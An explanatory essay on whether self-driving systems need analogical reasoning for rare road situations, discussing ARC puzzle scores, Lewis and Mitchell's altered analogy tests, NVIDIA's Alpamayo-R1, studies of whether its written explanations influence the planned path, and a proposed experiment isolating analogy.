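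Marcus wants some kind of reasoning, but not necessarily analogy. His example doesn't show that a car needs either, because an engineer could write a rule to stop for a crowd. Recognising that the street has become a parade route is harder, and a Waymo had trouble with something similar when it drove past barricades into a Denver farmers market.

He wrote the post days after California allowed Cruise and Waymo to operate around the clock throughout San Francisco. He warned that scaling up without a solution for rare cases was an accident waiting to happen. Less than two months later, a Cruise car dragged a woman along a street there. Waymo's injury record since then fits his warning much less well, but its trouble with floods, unlit traffic lights and closed freeway lanes fits his claim that there is always something new.

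### More data, more caution and the wrong analogy

Wider training may make analogy unnecessary in many of these cases. After retraining with RoG-DAgger, SimLingo stopped at completely blocked roads even though none of its new examples came from the test. But adding more data eventually helps less. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the chipmaker NVIDIA describes training one small driving model on different amounts of video. The error in its predicted path fell from 1.016 metres with 100,000 clips to 0.880 with 500,000, and then to 0.874 with two million. The amount of training was the same each time, so the larger sets might have helped more with longer training. An average over mostly ordinary driving could also hide a bigger gain in rare scenes.

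Caution can also replace some understanding, since a car doesn't have to know what an emu is to stop for one. But which action is cautious depends on what is in the road. The Waymo that slowed down for a flood in San Antonio, for example, should have stopped.

Slowing down treats a flood as a big puddle, which is a poor analogy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, gives a subtler example from his neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a stopped vehicle can block a whole one-way street:

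| What has stopped | Why | What Brooks would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ride-hailing car | The passenger is still indoors | Toot softly |
| Car outside a home for the elderly | Someone is helping a frail person | Wait quietly |
| Garbage truck | It stops every few yards | Keep back and take the first side street |
| Delivery truck | The driver is getting a signature | Wait, then stay behind it |
| Plumber's truck | The driver hasn't looked for a parking space | Use the horn |

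Every row shows the same visible relation, a vehicle ahead blocking the lane. The right action depends on why the driver stopped, which a neighbour can guess from the kind of truck and from knowing how people behave. A system that matched only positions and speeds would match the delivery truck to a garbage truck and turn off the street for no reason. Better analogies therefore require knowledge of people's purposes as well as a good matching method. Language models might supply some of that knowledge, since people often write about garbage trucks and deliveries.

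### What the ARC puzzles show about driving

Mitchell's best evidence against the networks of 2021 was a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares, each next to a changed version. The solver has to work out the change, such as "all the squares of one colour move to the right," and apply it to another grid. Mitchell considered ARC a test of analogy and said none of the systems she had discussed could handle it.

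Language models can now solve most ARC puzzles. As of July 24, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had verified scores of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the original type of puzzle, and 90.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on a private set of the original puzzles. At least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, though that doesn't mean a typical person could solve them all.

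These scores count against the third step of Mitchell's argument. She doubted that systems like GPT-3 would learn to abstract with enough data, and their successors do very well on ARC, the test she chose. The newer models may not solve the puzzles as people do, and their developers may have trained them on many similar ones. But if high ARC scores don't show that a model can reason by analogy, then low scores were weak evidence that earlier models couldn't.

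In a grid puzzle, the solver sees every square exactly, and the puzzle's author guarantees that a rule explains the change. Driving comes with no such guarantee, and most of what the car's cameras record is irrelevant. The car has to detect the emu and estimate its movement before it has any relation to reason about. It also has to act in time. Ten seconds would be quick for a model solving a puzzle, but a car at 60 mph travels about 270 metres in that time.

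ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the first two sets as tests of "passive fluid intelligence." The third uses interactive games whose rules the player has to discover, which is a little closer to driving. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on it in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out its solutions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Driving still differs from these games because a player can try a wrong move to find out what happens, while a car can't safely drive into the water to measure its depth.

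Earlier models did badly partly because they made the wrong analogy. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the two models, both of which scored under 1%, sometimes mistook a new environment for another game. They also identified an action's effect without working out the general rule behind it.

### Altered analogy problems

A high score can also depend on features of the test that shouldn't matter. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) took analogy problems on which language models had matched or beaten people and changed them without changing the reasoning they required. Fail2Drive does something similar with roads.

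In one type of problem, the solver fills the blank in a three-by-three grid of numbers. The blank had always been at the bottom right, so the two researchers moved it. They also replaced the digits with symbols.

| Solver | Original | Blank moved | Symbols instead of digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 could still locate the blank in all nine positions of a simple grid, so it hadn't simply misread the question. In another type of problem, "abcd" becomes "abce," and the solver must change "ijkl" in the same way. When Lewis and Mitchell shuffled some letters of the alphabet or replaced them with symbols, people's scores on the simplest problems stayed roughly constant, while the models' scores fell. On harder versions, people did poorly too.

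A third type of problem used stories. In one, a hungry mule wants to check whether some pears are rotten but can't reach them. The right match is a story about a girl who wants to check whether some records are bad but can't afford them, because the same causes lead to the same disappointment. In an earlier experiment by the researchers whose claims Lewis and Mitchell were testing, GPT-4 chose the right story in 16 of 18 such problems when that story came first, and in 11 when it came second.

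Those researchers defended their original conclusion against similar criticism in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024), which reports that language models can solve the altered-alphabet problems too. Lewis and Mitchell's results are also weak evidence about how Opus 5 or Astra would perform, because they tested models from 2023 with simple questions and no room to reason step by step. Their method is still useful for testing driving models, since one that makes good analogies should handle an emu coming from the left as well as a pedestrian coming from the right.

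### How Alpamayo-R1 chooses a path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 writes a short explanation and a driving path for each scene. It works as follows:

1. A vision network turns images from two front cameras into a form that a language model can process, together with a record of the car's recent movement.
2. The language model writes a sentence or two that links a driving decision to its cause, such as moving to the right to avoid construction barriers.
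3. A second network starts with random numbers and refines them in five steps into accelerations and curves for about the next six seconds.
4. A controller steers and brakes along the resulting path.

NVIDIA trained the model on recordings from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries. People or software labelled 700,000 clips with the driving decision and its cause. The decision had to come from a fixed list that included yielding and changing lanes, but the cause could be anything visible before the car acted. The labels therefore connect new causes to familiar actions, somewhat as an analogy would, although the model doesn't look up a familiar scene for comparison.

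The main closed-loop test used 75 difficult 20-second scenes from places outside the training data. Alpamayo-R1 left the drivable area in 11% of scenes (about eight), compared with 17% (about 13) for a version trained on the same clips without explanations. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of about one scene, which is well within the margin of error. The average distance between these events rose from 0.38 to 0.50 km. When NVIDIA left out close encounters that weren't the car's fault, the two versions were almost equal, at 0.87 and 0.86 km.

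These results are mildly encouraging, but NVIDIA chose the scenes for their dense traffic, not because they contained anything absent from training. Fail2Drive did include things absent from training, and SimLingo's score fell by 23% there despite its pretrained vision-language model. NVIDIA also drove a test car through city streets without human intervention, but does not report the mileage.

Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to make each decision, 70 of which go to writing the explanation. At 60 mph, the car travels 1.9 metres in those 70 milliseconds, which is acceptable. But the explanation is only 40 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time). At the same rate, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take 1.75 seconds, and the car would travel 47 metres in that time. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, calls long verbal reasoning too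 slow for real-time driving.

Waymo's design reduces this problem by running a faster network alongside its vision-language model. But the slower model can't help much with an emu three seconds away unless its answer comes quickly.

### Whether the explanation controls the car

NVIDIA noticed that better explanations don't automatically produce matching behaviour. It retrained a small version of the model with different rewards, graded its explanations from 0 to 5, and checked whether the path matched them.

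| Training | Grade for the explanation | Path matches the text | Close encounters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| With a reward for good explanations | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| With a further reward for matching | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| With a further reward for safety | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

Rewarding good explanations alone made the path match the explanations less often. Adding the reward for matching fixed this, although close encounters rose slightly. Close encounters fell most with the reward for safety.

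Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the explanation caused the action, since the same camera images could have led to both. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the network that generates Alpamayo's path has access to the images and the car's past movement as well as the text, so the path need not depend on the text.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested whether the explanation affects the planned path in a later version, Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers kept the scene the same and replaced the explanation with one that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The planned path hardly changed as long as the model had either the images or the movement history. Removing the explanation also left the path nearly the same. A second model, OpenREAD, responded slightly to the text, but only without images.

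The false explanations are an odd test, because a car that sees a pedestrian ought to ignore an instruction to accelerate. Removing the text is a fairer test, and it also made almost no difference. This doesn't contradict NVIDIA's better driving results, even if they hold for the newer version. Learning to write explanations may have improved what the network takes from the images, in which case the car could drive just as well without writing them. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* raises a similar possibility, that a faster model could keep the gains from training on explanations without reasoning that controls its actions.

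*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) adds another test, which edits the image to remove the object the explanation mentions, then has the model produce a new explanation and path. The image and text then agree, which avoids the problem with false explanations. But the missing object may change the path directly, rather than through the new explanation, so researchers also need to alter the text separately.

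Training might strengthen the connection between a model's explanations and its actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a reward for explanations that a separate model judges faithful to the action. The researchers trained on American data and tested on about 20,000 German scenes, so the test also involved a change of environment. But it compared predicted paths with recorded ones, which can't show whether more faithful reasoning prevents crashes.

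### Looking up similar cases

Some newer systems come closer to Mitchell's idea by retrieving past scenes. *VLADriver-RAG* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) searches for scenes with a similar structure, such as the same arrangement of road users and lanes, instead of scenes that look alike. It can also align two events that unfold at different speeds. Given the emu, it might retrieve a scene of a pedestrian crossing the road, whereas a search by appearance might retrieve a picture of an ostrich farm.

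VLADriver-RAG had a driving score of 89.12 on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. Its developers report this score as a record. Like other ordinary CARLA scores, it doesn't measure how well the system copes with unfamiliar scenes. Running the system on Fail2Drive's altered routes would be more informative.

*DriveVLA-M0* (2026), again using physical structure, retrieves cases that the driving model previously handled badly and uses them to adjust the model during the drive. The aim is to stop a car from repeating the same mistake in similar scenes. That would have been useful in Austin, where Waymo's cars kept passing school buses for weeks while engineers worked on a fix. But a model that changes during the drive is harder to check before release, and retrieving the wrong case could make the model worse.

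A driving system can use memory without reasoning by analogy. AD-Memo, the system in *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026), keeps written notes about the current drive, such as which car reached an all-way stop first. These notes could help at a dark traffic light, but they record what happened in that scene and don't compare it with another.

### An experiment that would isolate analogy

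None of these results separates analogy from more training data or better perception. A suitable experiment would start with one planner and give every version of it the true positions of all objects, so that perception couldn't explain any difference. The versions would differ only in the past cases they received:

| Version | Past cases |
| --- | --- |
| Plain | None |
| Same relations | Retrieved while driving, with different objects in the same relations |
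| Same objects | Retrieved while driving, with similar objects in different relations |
| Random | Chosen at random while driving |
| Retrained | None while driving, but further training on the cases that the "same relations" version can retrieve |

If analogy helps, the version with the same relations should do best in scenes with unfamiliar objects. Beating the retrained version would show that the benefit doesn't come only from extra data, and beating the random version would rule out a general benefit from extra input. The test also needs scenes where a familiar object does something new, such as a person walking along the lane instead of across it, because a planner that makes false analogies would do badly there.

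The researchers should then replace the retrieved case with an equally plausible one that calls for a different action. If the planned path stays the same, the planner isn't using the case, whatever explanation it writes.

The experiment would need roughly 300 independent scenes per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 55% and 66%, which is about the gain from RoG-DAgger's retraining. Driving every version through the same scenes could reduce that number. Fail2Drive has 100 altered routes, so someone would probably have to build more. The team could then repeat the experiment with cameras instead of true positions. If the advantage disappeared, better analogies would be of little use until the car could perceive the relations they depend on.
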